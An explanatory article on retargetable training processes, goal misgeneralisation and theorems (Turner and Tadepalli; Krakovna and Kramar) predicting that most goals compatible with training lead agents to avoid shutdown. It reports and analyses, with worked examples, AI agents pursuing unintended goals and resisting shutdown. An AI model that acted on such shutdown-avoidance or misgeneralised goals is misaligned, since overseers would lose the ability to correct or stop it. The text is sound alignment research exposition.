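# Retargetability of learned agents, goal misgeneralisation and the prediction of behaviour outside training

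## Background: rewards, learned goals and unfamiliar situations

A training process is retargetable if changing one of its inputs redirects it from one set of outcomes to another. The most important input here is the reward function, the rule that scores an agent's behaviour while it learns. Between 2021 and 2023 researchers proved a series of theorems that assume this property. According to these theorems, most of the goals an agent could have learned would lead it to keep its options open and avoid shutdown, even where training gives no direct evidence about what it will do. Researchers disagree about whether such theorems can predict the behaviour of real systems, and much of the disagreement is about what it means for a trained system to have a goal.

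### Reinforcement learning on a small grid

Reinforcement learning is a class of methods for training an agent to make a sequence of decisions. At each step the agent is in some state and picks an action. It then receives a number, called the reward, and moves to a new state that depends partly on the action. For example, the agent could be a mouse on an open five-by-five grid with a piece of cheese in the top-left corner. A state then consists of the positions of the mouse and the cheese, and the actions are moves up, down, left and right. The reward function gives 1 when the mouse reaches the cheese, which ends the episode, and 0 at every other step. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar mouse.

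The mouse's policy is the rule that picks a move in each state. For a grid this small, the policy could be a table with one row per state. In modern systems it is usually a neural network, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to make moves that led to reward more likely.

Designers usually want the reward sooner, so they shrink later rewards by a discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1. The total, called the return, is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where r₀ is the reward for the first move. If γ = 0.9 and the mouse starts in the bottom-right corner, it can reach the cheese on its eighth move at the earliest, for a return of 0.9⁷, about 0.48. If it arrives on the tenth, the return is 0.9⁹, about 0.39. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return, which on this grid means any policy that never takes a detour. There are seventy shortest routes from that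 corner, so the mouse has many optimal policies.

The discount factor γ also determines how much distant rewards count. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) interprets it as an assumption that the interaction has a 1 − γ probability of ending at the next step. When γ is 0, only the immediate reward matters. When γ is close enough to 1, a reward a thousand steps away counts almost as much as an immediate one, and some results about shutdown hold only for discount factors that high.

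### Why several goals fit the same training

Suppose the designer starts the mouse on random squares but always leaves the cheese in the top-left corner. After training, the mouse goes straight to that corner every time. We can't tell from its training record whether it has learned to go to the cheese or to the corner, because a second reward function, which gives reward for reaching the corner and ignores the cheese, makes the same policies optimal in every state the mouse has visited. If the mouse then starts in the centre with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, the two goals require moves in opposite directions.

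Many other goals also fit the mouse's behaviour in training. The mouse and the cheese can each be on any of 25 squares, which makes 625 states, and training covers only the 25 with the cheese in the top-left corner. The cheese never moves during an episode, so the mouse cannot reach the other 600 states from those 25, and the rewards in those 600 states have no effect on which moves are optimal in training. Even if every reward has to be 0 or 1, there are 2⁶⁰⁰ ways to assign them, a number with 181 digits. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, call the set of all reward functions that fit an agent's training behaviour the training-compatible goal set. Most of the functions in this set look like noise to a person, and it is far from obvious that they should be given the same weight as "go to the cheese".

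A little variety in training may not remove the ambiguity. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider a training set in which only a small share α of the layouts distinguishes the intended goal from its rival, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A corner-seeking mouse loses nothing on the ordinary layouts and at most 1 on each unusual one, so its average shortfall is at most α. Real training stops short of the optimum. If any policy within ε of the best return is acceptable, and α is no larger than ε, then the corner-seeking policy is still acceptable. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a related lemma, which shows that training that is ambiguous between two substantially different goals may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere. Both results show that this kind of failure is possible, but not how likely it is.

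### Goal misgeneralisation

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent trained with a correct reward competently pursues an unintended goal out of distribution, meaning in situations unlike those in training. In the best-known case, an agent in the video game CoinRun ran past the coin it had learned to reach. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) define the phenomenon as occurring when an agent earns little reward in a new environment but still acts capably, as if it were optimising some other reward.

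To make "as if" precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path. One treats the policy as an agent pursuing some reward function, the other as a device that merely maps states to moves. They tried this on a gridworld where the start and the goal stay fixed in training. When the goal moved, one policy navigated reliably to the old location, and the agent explanation received a probability of 0.9999. When the start moved, a policy that had memorised its route got stuck, and the agent explanation received a probability of only 0.07. For a policy that found the goal from anywhere, the probability was also 0.9999. The measure thus detects behaviour directed at any goal, and only the low reward shows that the goal is the wrong one. Langosco and colleagues concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

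*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a broader definition that covers any learning system. A system misgeneralises its goal in a new setting if it is capable of the intended task there, meaning that a little tuning would make it do the task well, but its actual behaviour fits some other goal. On this definition, a corner-seeking mouse misgeneralises its goal if slight retraining would have it fetching cheese from anywhere. If the mouse cannot find its way around the rest of the grid, it has lost its competence instead. The paper calls its definition of capability provisional and does not specify how much tuning counts as a little.

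Goal misgeneralisation does more harm when the agent is competent. In one of Shah and colleagues' tests, an agent skilfully followed a misleading guide and accumulated negative reward, whereas random movement would usually have scored 0 or 1. The usual remedies for poor generalisation can also backfire. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a better model of the world can help an agent plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

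A wrongly specified reward is a separate fault. Suppose the designer, to draw the mouse in, gives it a reward of 1 for every step it spends beside the cheese. With a high discount factor, the best policy is to stay there indefinitely and never eat. This mouse scores very well on its training reward, whereas the corner-seeking mouse scores badly on its training reward as soon as the cheese moves. A single system can have both faults, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes, so bad behaviour after deployment is not enough to identify the cause.

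### Inductive bias

If many goals fit the training data equally well, something other than the data must determine which one the agent learns. Inductive bias is the tendency of an architecture and training algorithm to find some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) traces the idea to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who used "bias" for any basis for choosing between generalisations other than their agreement with the training examples. He argued that no learner can predict anything new without one. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) describes "soft" biases, which favour some solutions but leave a large space of them open.

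A simple linear model can predict the mouse's reward from two features, "on the cheese" and "in the corner". In training, both features equal 1 on the rewarded square and 0 everywhere else, so any two weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. Suppose both weights start at zero and the model is trained by gradient descent, which changes the weights in whichever direction reduces the error fastest. The two weights change by the same amount at each step and finish at one half each. When the cheese is no longer in the corner, the model predicts half the reward in each place. If the corner feature is rescaled before training to read 2 instead of 1, the data carry the same information, but the model predicts four-fifths of the reward in the corner and one-fifth at the cheese.

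When several linear models fit the training data perfectly, gradient descent picks the one with the smallest weights. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) calls this kind of bias implicit in deep learning generally, because the designers of the algorithm did not build it in. That makes the bias hard to predict for a large network. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn an unintended goal when it rests on simpler features than the intended goal, or when it offers more frequent reward. Chance also plays a part, since two networks with different random starting parameters can settle on different solutions.

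### Training reward, learned goal, ascribed goal

The word "goal" covers at least three things in this literature, and arguments often slide from one to another.

The training reward is a number that the designer's code computes and the training algorithm uses to adjust the policy. Textbooks encourage readers to confuse this reward with the goal an agent learns. *Reinforcement Learning* introduces the subject by giving the agent the goal of maximising expected reward, which is a fine way to state the problem but does not establish what any particular network has learned. Alexander Turner, who proved several of the theorems, has argued that trained agents generally do not optimise reward.

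The learned goal is the outcome that the trained agent's behaviour is actually directed at. For the mouse, this could be the cheese, the corner, a mixture of the two, or something with no simple description. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training instils a goal, in the form of internal representations of favoured and disfavoured outcomes, and for simplicity they treat it as a reward function. They list this among the assumptions that need further investigation.

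An ascribed goal is part of an observer's description of an agent. One observer of the mouse in training may say that it is after the cheese, another that it is after the corner, and both descriptions fit. Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation in terms of ascribed goals, borrowing the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of an "intentional stance", which means explaining a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had aims. Because their definition does not require any internal representation of a goal, even a clear demonstration of goal misgeneralisation is not by itself evidence that the network contains anything like a reward function.

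### Two questions about retargeting

The mouse's training process can be aimed at a different outcome. If the designer rewards reaching the bottom-right corner instead and trains a new mouse, it will go there. Whether a trained mouse can be redirected depends on the goal it learned. The designer can redirect a cheese-seeking mouse by moving the cheese, but a corner-seeking mouse will go to the top left wherever the cheese is. The same training process, with the same reward function, could have produced either mouse.

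The theorems are about the process that produces a policy. In Krakovna and Kramar's version, the retargetable object is an algorithm that takes a reward function and returns a policy, and the formal definition describes how the algorithm's output changes when someone reassigns the rewards. In the theorems, retargetability is a reason to expect that most of the policies the process could produce would avoid shutdown, which is the opposite of a guarantee that people can correct the finished policy.

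Retraining a finished agent falls between the two cases, because the second round of training starts from an already trained network. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to seek one object in a maze and then retrained them to seek another. The agents kept preferences for features of the first object, including features that were irrelevant to the second task. Developers of large language models also train in stages, so the reward function of the latest stage is only one influence on the result.

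### Probable and predictive

In 2023 Rohin Shah, first author on the 2022 paper on goal misgeneralisation, proposed a test for any notion of an "objective" used in an argument about AI risk. The notion should be probable, meaning that there is good reason to think the systems people actually build will have an objective in that sense. It should also be predictive, meaning that someone who knows a system has such an objective, and has seen how it behaves in training, can forecast important parts of its behaviour in new situations.

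Shah could not find a notion of an objective that both probably applies to trained networks and helps predict what they do in new situations. The training reward certainly exists, but knowing it is not enough to predict where the mouse goes when the cheese moves. Ascribing a goal from training behaviour is easy but no more informative, since 2⁶⁰⁰ goals fit that behaviour. If the objective were a distinct part of the network that scores outcomes, while the rest searches for plans that score well, knowing it would allow strong predictions, but there is no firm argument that deep learning produces networks of this kind. A weaker notion, "something like optimisation towards some goal", is likely to apply but is too vague to predict much. Shah still found the arguments for risk plausible and serious enough to justify work on the problem, but he did not think they supported confidence.

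Krakovna and Kramar, who use both adjectives in their title, have a good reply on prediction. An observer need not know which goal the agent learned if nearly all the candidates recommend the same action on the point of interest. We cannot infer from the mouse's training that it will go to the corner, but we might infer that it will avoid shutdown, if most of the compatible goals favour that. It remains to show that training is likely to produce such an agent. Their argument assumes that trained agents behave optimally for some goal in the compatible set, and that training is equally likely to pick any goal in that set. In the two-feature model above, training already favours some goals over others. The theorems and experiments that follow have to meet both standards, because a proof can support predictions about an agent that nobody is likely to train.

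## The retargetability theorems

In 2020 Alex Flint proposed a definition of optimisation that applies to physical systems as well as to algorithms. He defined an optimising system as one in which some part of the world moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations, from a wide range of starting points and despite disturbances on the way. A robot that carries a vase to a particular spot fits the definition, and so does a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley. Flint called systems like the robot retargetable, because a small change can direct them to a different target. Altering a few of the robot's memory registers would make it deliver the vase somewhere else just as reliably, whereas no such small change would make the ball roll to a different place.

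Alexander Turner adapted the idea for theorems about how agents come to have their policies. Turner allowed the change to be physically large, as long as it was a change to a single input. Flint had suggested picturing this as a function that takes a goal, such as a latitude and longitude, and returns a robot that pursues it. In the theorems, the input is usually a reward function instead of a goal, and the output can be a probability distribution over policies because training involves chance.

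### Optimal policies

Turner's first theorems, which predate this use of Flint's idea, covered only agents that behave optimally. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) studies what such agents usually do when we know the environment but not the reward function. The environment is a finite Markov decision process, which has a fixed list of states and actions and lets the agent always see what state it is in.

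The paper measures the power of a state by how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the highest expected return available from state s under the reward function R, and E is the average over some distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent cannot affect. The factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a state it cannot leave collects the same reward forever, so the POWER of that state is 1/2. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to a neighbouring state and stay there, it can pick the better of two rewards, and POWER rises to 2/3.

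Averages like this depend on which reward functions they include. If the only reward function considered gives 1 for being dead and 0 for everything else, no state has more POWER than the dead one. Turner and colleagues therefore compare each reward function with its own orbit, the set of all versions produced by reassigning its reward values among the states. For any two actions, they count how many reward functions in the orbit make each one better.

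Their result about shutdown concerns agents that maximise average reward per step over an unlimited future, which is the limiting case γ = 1. Only where such an agent settles matters, because rewards along the way do not affect the long-run average. If the agent could settle in any of several states, then for each of those states, the reward functions in any orbit that favour settling there never outnumber those that favour settling elsewhere. A policy that settles elsewhere may still pass through an ordinary state, but it has to avoid a "game over" state altogether because the agent could not leave it. If the designers represent shutdown as a "game over" state, optimal agents will therefore tend to avoid shutdown.

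This is not true by definition, because optimal agents need not seek what the formula calls power. In one small environment from the paper's appendix, with random rewards as above, one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and the other to a state with POWER 2/3, but the second action is optimal with probability 2/3. POWER is a mean, so a few large gains can raise it, whereas the probability that an action is optimal depends only on how often it is the better one.

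Turner and colleagues stated that the theorems covered only optimal policies in finite environments with the required symmetries, and that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal. They expected the conclusions to generalise but had not shown that they do.

### Retargetability in place of optimality

Later in 2021 Turner argued that optimality was not the important assumption. A version of the same result holds for a satisficer, an agent that picks at random from all the outcomes whose utility reaches some threshold. Turner traced this to two facts that don't depend on optimality: a more powerful agent can bring about more outcomes, and there are more ways to choose something from a large set than from a small one.

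Turner and Tadepalli (2022) turned this into a general theorem in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. Their introductory example is the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can get either a cherry or an apple. Suppose that these are the only three endings and that the agent picks the one with the highest utility. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to them.

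| Death | Cherry | Apple | Ending chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Two assignments favour death and four favour survival. Swapping the utility of death with that of cherry or apple in the two death rows produces each of the four survival rows exactly once. In the first row, the swap with cherry gives (5, 10, 0) and the swap with apple gives (0, 5, 10). In the second row, the same swaps give (0, 10, 5) and (5, 0, 10).

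To state this generally, let A = {death} and B = {cherry, apple}. Let θ be the parameter given to the decision procedure, here the list of three utilities, and let Θ be the set of all parameters under consideration. Let f(B | θ) be the probability that the procedure ends with an outcome in B. The orbit of θ is the set of all members of Θ that are permutations of θ, so the six rows of the table form one orbit.

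"B beats A for most parameters" means that, in every orbit, at least n times as many members have f(B | θ) > f(A | θ) as have f(A | θ) > f(B | θ). Ties are left out of both counts. B is then at least as likely as A for at least n/(n + 1) of each orbit. For the maximising Pac-Man, n is 2, so the fraction is at least two-thirds.

A procedure is simply retargetable from A to B if one fixed permutation turns every parameter that favours A into one that favours B. Swapping death and cherry does this for the maximising Pac-Man. If Θ contains all the permuted parameters, simple retargetability gives n = 1, which means that in every orbit at least as many parameters favour B as favour A.

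A larger n takes more permutations. A procedure is n-fold retargetable from A to B if, for each orbit, we can choose n permutations φ₁, …, φₙ that meet three conditions for all the parameters in the orbit that favour A:

1. Each permutation turns each of these parameters into one that favours B.
2. The resulting parameters all belong to Θ.
3. Two different permutations never produce the same result, even from two different starting parameters.

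The main theorem is that if a procedure is n-fold retargetable from A to B, then B beats A for most parameters by a factor of at least n. The proof is a count. Take any orbit, and let O_A be the set of its members that favour A and O_B the set of those that favour B. Apply φ₁ to everything in O_A. By the first two conditions, all the results lie in O_B. Every permutation has an inverse, so φ₁ never sends two parameters to the same place, and the copy φ₁(O_A) has exactly as many members as O_A. The same is true of φ₂, φ₃ and the rest. By the third condition, no two of these copies overlap. O_B therefore contains n separate sets, each the size of O_A:

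|O_B| ≥ |φ₁(O_A)| + … + |φₙ(O_A)| = n|O_A|

In the Pac-Man table, O_A has two rows. The two swaps produce two separate copies of O_A, and together these copies make up all four survival rows.

The theorem fails without the third condition. Turner and Tadepalli construct a rule that, put in terms of the utilities above, chooses death for (0, 10, 5), (5, 0, 10) and (10, 5, 0) and survival for the other three assignments. Swapping death with cherry turns all three death assignments into survival assignments, and so does swapping death with apple. As before, there are two successful swaps, but both lead to the same three survival assignments, so the ratio of survival to death is one to one instead of two to one.

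In the earlier paper, Turner and colleagues could guarantee only that at least half of every orbit makes it optimal to avoid a given end state, however many other places the agent could settle. The new theorem gives a guarantee that grows with the number of alternatives, settling a question the earlier paper had left open. In a toy environment with one dead end and three other resting places, at least three-quarters of every orbit makes it optimal to avoid the dead end. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that for Pac-Man, which has thousands of possible endings, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes immediate death optimal.

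The proof does not involve an environment or learning, nor does it assume that the agent is competent, and θ can be any parameter whose parts can be rearranged. The theorem is therefore very general, but the only way to connect it to a real training process is to check that the process meets the three conditions.

### Which procedures qualify

Turner and Tadepalli prove a result that avoids checking the conditions one parameter at a time, which would be impractical for most procedures. Suppose that B contains n separate copies of A, meaning that relabelling outcomes can map A onto n different parts of B without changing what is available overall. Suppose also that the procedure's choice depends only on the expected utilities of the available options. Then the procedure favours B over A for most utility functions, by a factor of n. The result covers agents that maximise expected utility, agents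 that draw a few options at random and take the best, and quantilisers, which choose at random from the top fraction of options. It also covers agents that minimise utility. For example, a Pac-Man agent that seeks the worst ending survives under four of the six assignments, because death is the worst ending in only two.

Satisficers are on the list too, though here "most" turns out to promise less than one might expect. With a threshold of 3, the two endings worth 10 and 5 both pass, and the satisficer picks either with probability one-half. If death has utility 0, Pac-Man is certain to survive, which happens in two assignments. In the other four, death passes along with one of the fruits, and Pac-Man dies half the time. The relation holds because no assignment makes death the likelier result. A caption in the paper puts the share of assignments that strictly favour survival at two-thirds,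 but its own figures give one-third, with the rest tied. (Averaged over all six assignments, the chance of survival is still two-thirds.)

An agent that ignores its utilities and picks one of the three endings at random survives with probability two-thirds, whatever the assignment. It counts as retargetable because the definition only places a requirement on parameters that make death more likely than survival, and this agent has none. This is a strange use of the word, since nobody can redirect such an agent. The two-thirds figure also depends on the agent picking an *ending* at random and then navigating to it, because a Pac-Man that picked each *move* at random would run into a ghost early in the game.

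For a procedure that learns, Turner and Tadepalli analyse a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among a few actions with unknown rewards. There are five actions, and each always pays the same amount. The learner usually repeats the action that has looked best so far, but with probability ε it explores by trying another one. After T trials it commits to the best action it has found. The probability that this is the truly best action is at least

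1 − (1 − ε/4)ᵀ

With 100 trials and ε = 0.1, this comes to about 0.92. The learner then behaves much like a maximiser, and swapping the reward of any one action with that of each of the other four redirects it in four different ways, which makes it four-fold retargetable. So for at least four-fifths of each orbit, it is at least as likely to learn one of the other four actions as the original one. The argument needs enough exploration. With ε = 0.01, the same formula gives a lower bound of only 0.22, and the approximation in the proof no longer holds.

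A procedure that always picks the same action, whatever the rewards, is not retargetable. If it always sends Pac-Man to the left, he dies under all six assignments. Turner has pointed to imitation learning as a more realistic exception. A system that learns to copy human demonstrations has no utility function to permute, and it has a built-in bias towards the kind of behaviour in the demonstrations.

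The theorem applies whether the parameter sets rewards for actions or for final outcomes, but the two cases can support opposite predictions. Suppose that an agent at the top of a ladder can climb down safely or take one of four other actions, all fatal. If the rewards attach to the first action, the bandit learner tends to pick a fatal one because there are more of them. If the rewards attach to final outcomes, an optimal planner tends to climb down, because survival opens up many more outcomes than death does. Turner and Tadepalli regard retargetability over actions as both less worrying and less useful than retargetability over outcomes.

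### Montezuma's Revenge

The paper's extended example concerns whether an agent leaves the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari adventure game. The player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. Rewards are rare, which makes the game notoriously hard for learning agents.

Suppose an idealised planner knows every screen it could be looking at after 1,000 steps and steers towards the one with the highest reward. Far more of those screens require leaving the first room than can be reached by staying in it, because the other rooms, the items and the score can be combined in many ways. If there are n times as many screens of the first kind, rounding n down, the planner tends to leave by a factor of n. Some agents might leave the room, come back and finish on a screen they could have reached without leaving. The proof allows for such detours, which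 can only add to the number of departures.

A more realistic reward function gives a fixed reward for each key, sword, torch and amulet that the agent holds at the end, rather than a separate reward for every screen. The parameter θ is then a list of four numbers. If the agent stays in the first room, it can finish with a key or with nothing. If it leaves, it can finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. When the rewards are positive, swapping the key's reward with each of the other three gives a factor of 3, so at least three-quarters of each orbit favours leaving or favours neither option.

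All of this is still about a perfect planner. The paper then considers three learning algorithms of increasing ability.

DQN (deep Q-network) is an algorithm that DeepMind used in 2015 to play many Atari games. In published tests it scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, meaning it never reached even the first key. Because it never receives a reward for any item, its training goes the same way whatever the four rewards are. Rearranging the rewards cannot get it out of the first room, so it is not retargetable in this sense.

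A hypothetical better explorer can get through the next three rooms and pick up a sword. Suppose the rewards for the items are positive and all different. If training produces an agent that stays in the first room with its key, Turner and Tadepalli reason, the key must have a higher reward than the sword. If the two rewards are swapped, training produces an agent that fetches the sword. The explorer is therefore simply retargetable out of the first room. The example is slightly untidy, because the agent can also finish with both a sword and a key. An agent that reliably did so would leave the first room under any positive rewards, so the swap only changes the behaviour of an agent that settles for one item.

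Go-Explore, one of the first algorithms to solve the game, returns to promising places it has already visited and explores from there. It can discover a much larger range of final inventories, so it should be even more retargetable.

Turner and Tadepalli did not train agents with the rewards swapped in any of these three cases. They infer the claim about DQN from published scores, the better explorer is hypothetical, and they only expect the claim about Go-Explore to hold.

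They also had to leave out the reward function that gives zero for every item. With no reward to learn from, an agent tends to stay in the first room because of its inductive bias. Rearranging four zeros changes nothing, so no permutation can redirect the agent. If Θ contains even one parameter like this, the whole procedure fails the definition.

### From proof to speculation

The counting theorem, the shortcut for expected utility and the results about idealised planners all have full proofs. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that the step from there to advanced trained agents is speculative. They suspect that more impressive training methods are often impressive *because* people can retarget them. A method that can train a robot only to clean rooms is less useful than one that can train it for any household task. They also give an example from the game Montezuma's Revenge. If the reward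 is 1 for remaining at the start and 0 for everything else, any reasonable method will learn to stay there. If the reward is moved to the end of the game, only a method that explores very well will learn to win.

They suggest that a highly trained agent may pursue goals that it represents internally, and that different reward functions would instil different goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would presumably change their priorities. They predict that, if this is right, advanced reinforcement learning will produce power-seeking policies for most settings of the reward function. Turner later came to think that the 2021 paper, and to a lesser extent this one, had wrongly treated reward as what trained agents pursue.

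The link between competence and retargetability is plausible, but only for situations that occur in training. DQN fails because rewards in rooms it never visits cannot influence what it learns, and the same applies to any situation absent from training, however competent the agent. If neither shutdown nor its alternatives occur during training, swapping their rewards does not change the trained policy, and the agent's behaviour in those situations depends on inductive bias. The 2022 theorem takes the training reward as its parameter, so it gives no direct prediction about these cases, which are the ones of most interest. Krakovna and Kramar's shutdown theorem avoids this problem by rearranging the values in the learned goal instead.

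People can test for retargetability within the range of training. Turner's 2021 criterion requires a training process to be at least as likely to produce the counterpart of the old outcome after the rewards are swapped as it was to produce the old outcome before. For example, a simulated robot that learns to run along one axis when rewarded for doing so should learn to run along the other axis when the reward moves there. An experimenter could try this for many reward functions. If the trained agents' behaviour does not change with the reward, any tendency they share must have a cause other than retargetability.

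### Realistic rewards and circular majorities

Even when a procedure meets all three conditions, the theorem gives a count of parameters, not a probability. Four of the six Pac-Man assignments favour survival, but a designer who always chooses (10, 5, 0) gets an agent that always dies. To conclude that a particular agent will survive with probability two-thirds, we would need to know that all six assignments were equally likely to be used. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in their earlier paper that people may be more likely to specify some members of an orbit than others, and that designers usually try to write good reward functions. They reply that it may still be hard to find the members of an orbit that do not encourage harmful power-seeking. That may well be true, but it is an argument about designers and needs separate evidence.

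The simplest way to meet the second condition is to let Θ contain every permutation of every parameter. Turner has called this assumption unrealistic, because people reward agents for observable features such as points or touchdowns, and most permutations of such a reward function would look like random noise. Suppose a designer would consider only (10, 5, 0), (10, 0, 5) and (5, 10, 0). Two of these favour death. The theorem does not apply, because there is only one survival assignment for the swaps to produce.

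Turner tried to relax the assumption by permuting the weights on features instead of the rewards of individual states, which sometimes strengthens the result. In one small grid, an agent can reach two end states by going left and three by going right. Permuting the rewards of individual states guarantees only that at least half of each orbit favours going right. If reward depends only on the shape drawn on a square, with triangles on the left and a circle and a star on the right, permuting the weights on shapes raises the guarantee to two-thirds.

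The result no longer holds with other features. Suppose reward is a weighted sum of the agent's two coordinates, and going left leads to (−1, −1) while going right leads to (1, 1). If both weights are negative, the agent goes left. Swapping the weights does not change this, so the agent goes left for every reward function in the orbit. Something similar would happen in StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources, if the reward put a negative weight on every resource. Turner expects that training would then produce an agent that throws its resources away and does not care whether it loses.

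Allowing more complicated objectives does not necessarily help either. If an agent's utility can depend on its entire history of actions as well as observations, there is no tendency towards survival. A dead Pac-Man's button presses still count as actions, so there are as many possible histories in which he dies at once as in which he lives. If utility depends only on observations, all the histories in which he dies at once count as one, because a dead Pac-Man sees the same screen whatever he presses, and the tendency is strong. It is weaker when utility depends on individual states. The strength of the conclusion therefore depends heavily on which kinds of objective we count.

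Θ only has to contain the swapped versions of the parameters that favour A, not every permutation. Adding plausible objectives that favour survival can therefore only help the theorem apply, while adding objectives that favour death makes the condition harder to meet. This requirement is weaker, but the mathematics does not determine which objectives are plausible, so someone still has to specify them.

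The word "most" also causes a difficulty because, as a reader of the 2022 paper pointed out, the relation can form a cycle. In one example, there are three outcomes, X, Y and Z, and an orbit of three parameter settings. The entries below give each outcome's probability in sixths.

| Outcome | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Y | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 3 | 1 |

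X is more likely than Y under settings 2 and 3, Y is more likely than Z under settings 1 and 3, and Z is more likely than X under settings 1 and 2. Each outcome is more likely than the next under two settings and less likely under one, the same factor as in the Pac-Man example, and no outcome ranks first overall. The same cycle can occur in an election with three candidates, when a different majority prefers each candidate to the next. Even without a cycle, the majorities can consist of different parameters. If X is more likely than Y for two-thirds of the parameters in an orbit, and Y is more likely than Z for two-thirds, both may hold for as few as one-third.

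Circles cannot arise when the procedure gives only yes-or-no answers, such as whether an outcome is optimal, because the comparison then depends only on how many settings give a yes for each outcome. They can arise when the answers are probabilities, as they are for a training process that involves chance. The reader proposed adding up each outcome's probability over the whole orbit instead of counting wins, which gives a three-way tie in this example. Proving a theorem about those sums requires a stronger kind of retargetability, in which the swap must put B ahead by at least as much as A was ahead before.

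## A shutdown theorem for goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar apply Turner and Tadepalli's counting argument to the goal an agent has learned instead of the reward used in training. They prove that if an agent enters a new situation where one action would shut it down, most of the goals that fit its training favour some other action.

### The setting

The environment is a finite Markov decision process, and a goal is a list θ of rewards, one for each state. The states are divided into S_train, which the agent visited during training, and S_ood (out of distribution), which it did not. Training with the reward function θ* produces a policy that picks an action in every visited state. A goal θ belongs to the training-compatible goal set, G_T, if the action the policy picks in each visited state has the highest expected reward under θ.

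Now suppose the agent is in an unvisited state, s_new. One of its actions there leads with certainty to a shutdown state, s_term, which it can never leave. The agent receives the reward for s_term once, on arrival. Its other actions lead elsewhere, but never back to a state from training. All rewards are zero or positive.

The proof relies on recurrent states, which the agent can keep returning to, such as the charging dock of a robot on patrol. A state is recurrent if some policy that starts there is certain to come back to it. The agent must also be able to reach the state from s_new, and Krakovna and Kramar show that a single policy can both reach it and keep returning to it. The agent heads for the state until it reaches any point from which the returning policy is certain to get there, then follows the returning policy.

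### Swapping two rewards

To compare a recurrent state with shutdown, Krakovna and Kramar add up the agent's visits to it, with later visits counting for less:

V = E[γ⁰·v₁ + γ¹·v₂ + γ²·v₃ + …]

Here vₜ is 1 if the agent is in the recurrent state at step t after leaving s_new, and 0 otherwise. V is the expected discounted visit count. The shutdown state has a count of exactly 1, because the agent arrives there at step 1 and collects its reward only once. If the agent can be sure of reaching a recurrent state, it visits that state infinitely often, so V grows without limit as γ approaches 1 and is above 1 once γ is high enough. We say that a state qualifies if its count is above 1.

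Suppose that a state qualifies and that θ makes shutdown optimal. Let r(term) and r(rec) be the rewards that θ gives to shutdown and to the recurrent state. Leaving out a factor of γ common to both options, shutting down earns r(term), and revisiting earns at least V × r(rec). It may earn more, because other states on the route can pay too. Since shutdown is optimal,

r(term) ≥ V × r(rec)

and since V is above 1, r(term) must be larger than r(rec). If we swap the two rewards, shutting down earns only r(rec), and revisiting earns at least V × r(term), which is more. The new goal makes the agent avoid shutdown.

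For example, suppose V is 2.8, shutdown is worth 6, the recurrent state is worth 2 and everything else is worth 0. Shutting down earns 6 and revisiting the recurrent state earns 5.6, so the agent shuts down. After the swap, shutting down earns 2 and revisiting earns 16.8, so the agent avoids shutdown.

The paper omits one exception. If a goal assigns zero to shutdown and to everything else the agent can reach, all actions are equally good and the swap changes nothing. This doesn't matter if we leave ties out of the count, but an algorithm that always broke these ties in favour of shutdown would violate the theorem.

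There is one possible swap for each of the n qualifying states. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem also requires that two different swaps never produce the same goal, even from different starting goals. Suppose X and Y both qualify. A goal that favours shutdown values it above both, so X is worth more than Y after a swap with X, and Y is worth more than X after a swap with Y. The two resulting goals must therefore differ. It follows that the learned goal is n-fold retargetable away from shutdown, and that in every orbit within G_T, at least n of every n + 1 goals avoid shutdown, ties aside.

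The true share may be higher, because a goal can lead the agent to avoid shutdown even if it gives no state a higher reward than shutdown. With V at 2.8, for example, an agent whose goal gives 2 to shutdown and 1 to the recurrent state avoids shutdown, because the repeated rewards of 1 add up to more than the single reward of 2.

### What the discount factor does

Suppose the agent needs ten steps to reach a loop of five states, which it can then go round forever. It visits the first state of the loop at steps 10, 15, 20 and so on, which gives

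V = γ⁹ + γ¹⁴ + γ¹⁹ + … = γ⁹ / (1 − γ⁵)

At γ = 0.9 the ratio is 0.387/0.410, or about 0.95, so the state does not qualify. At γ = 0.95 the ratio is 0.630/0.226, or about 2.8, and the state qualifies. The threshold is at about γ = 0.903.

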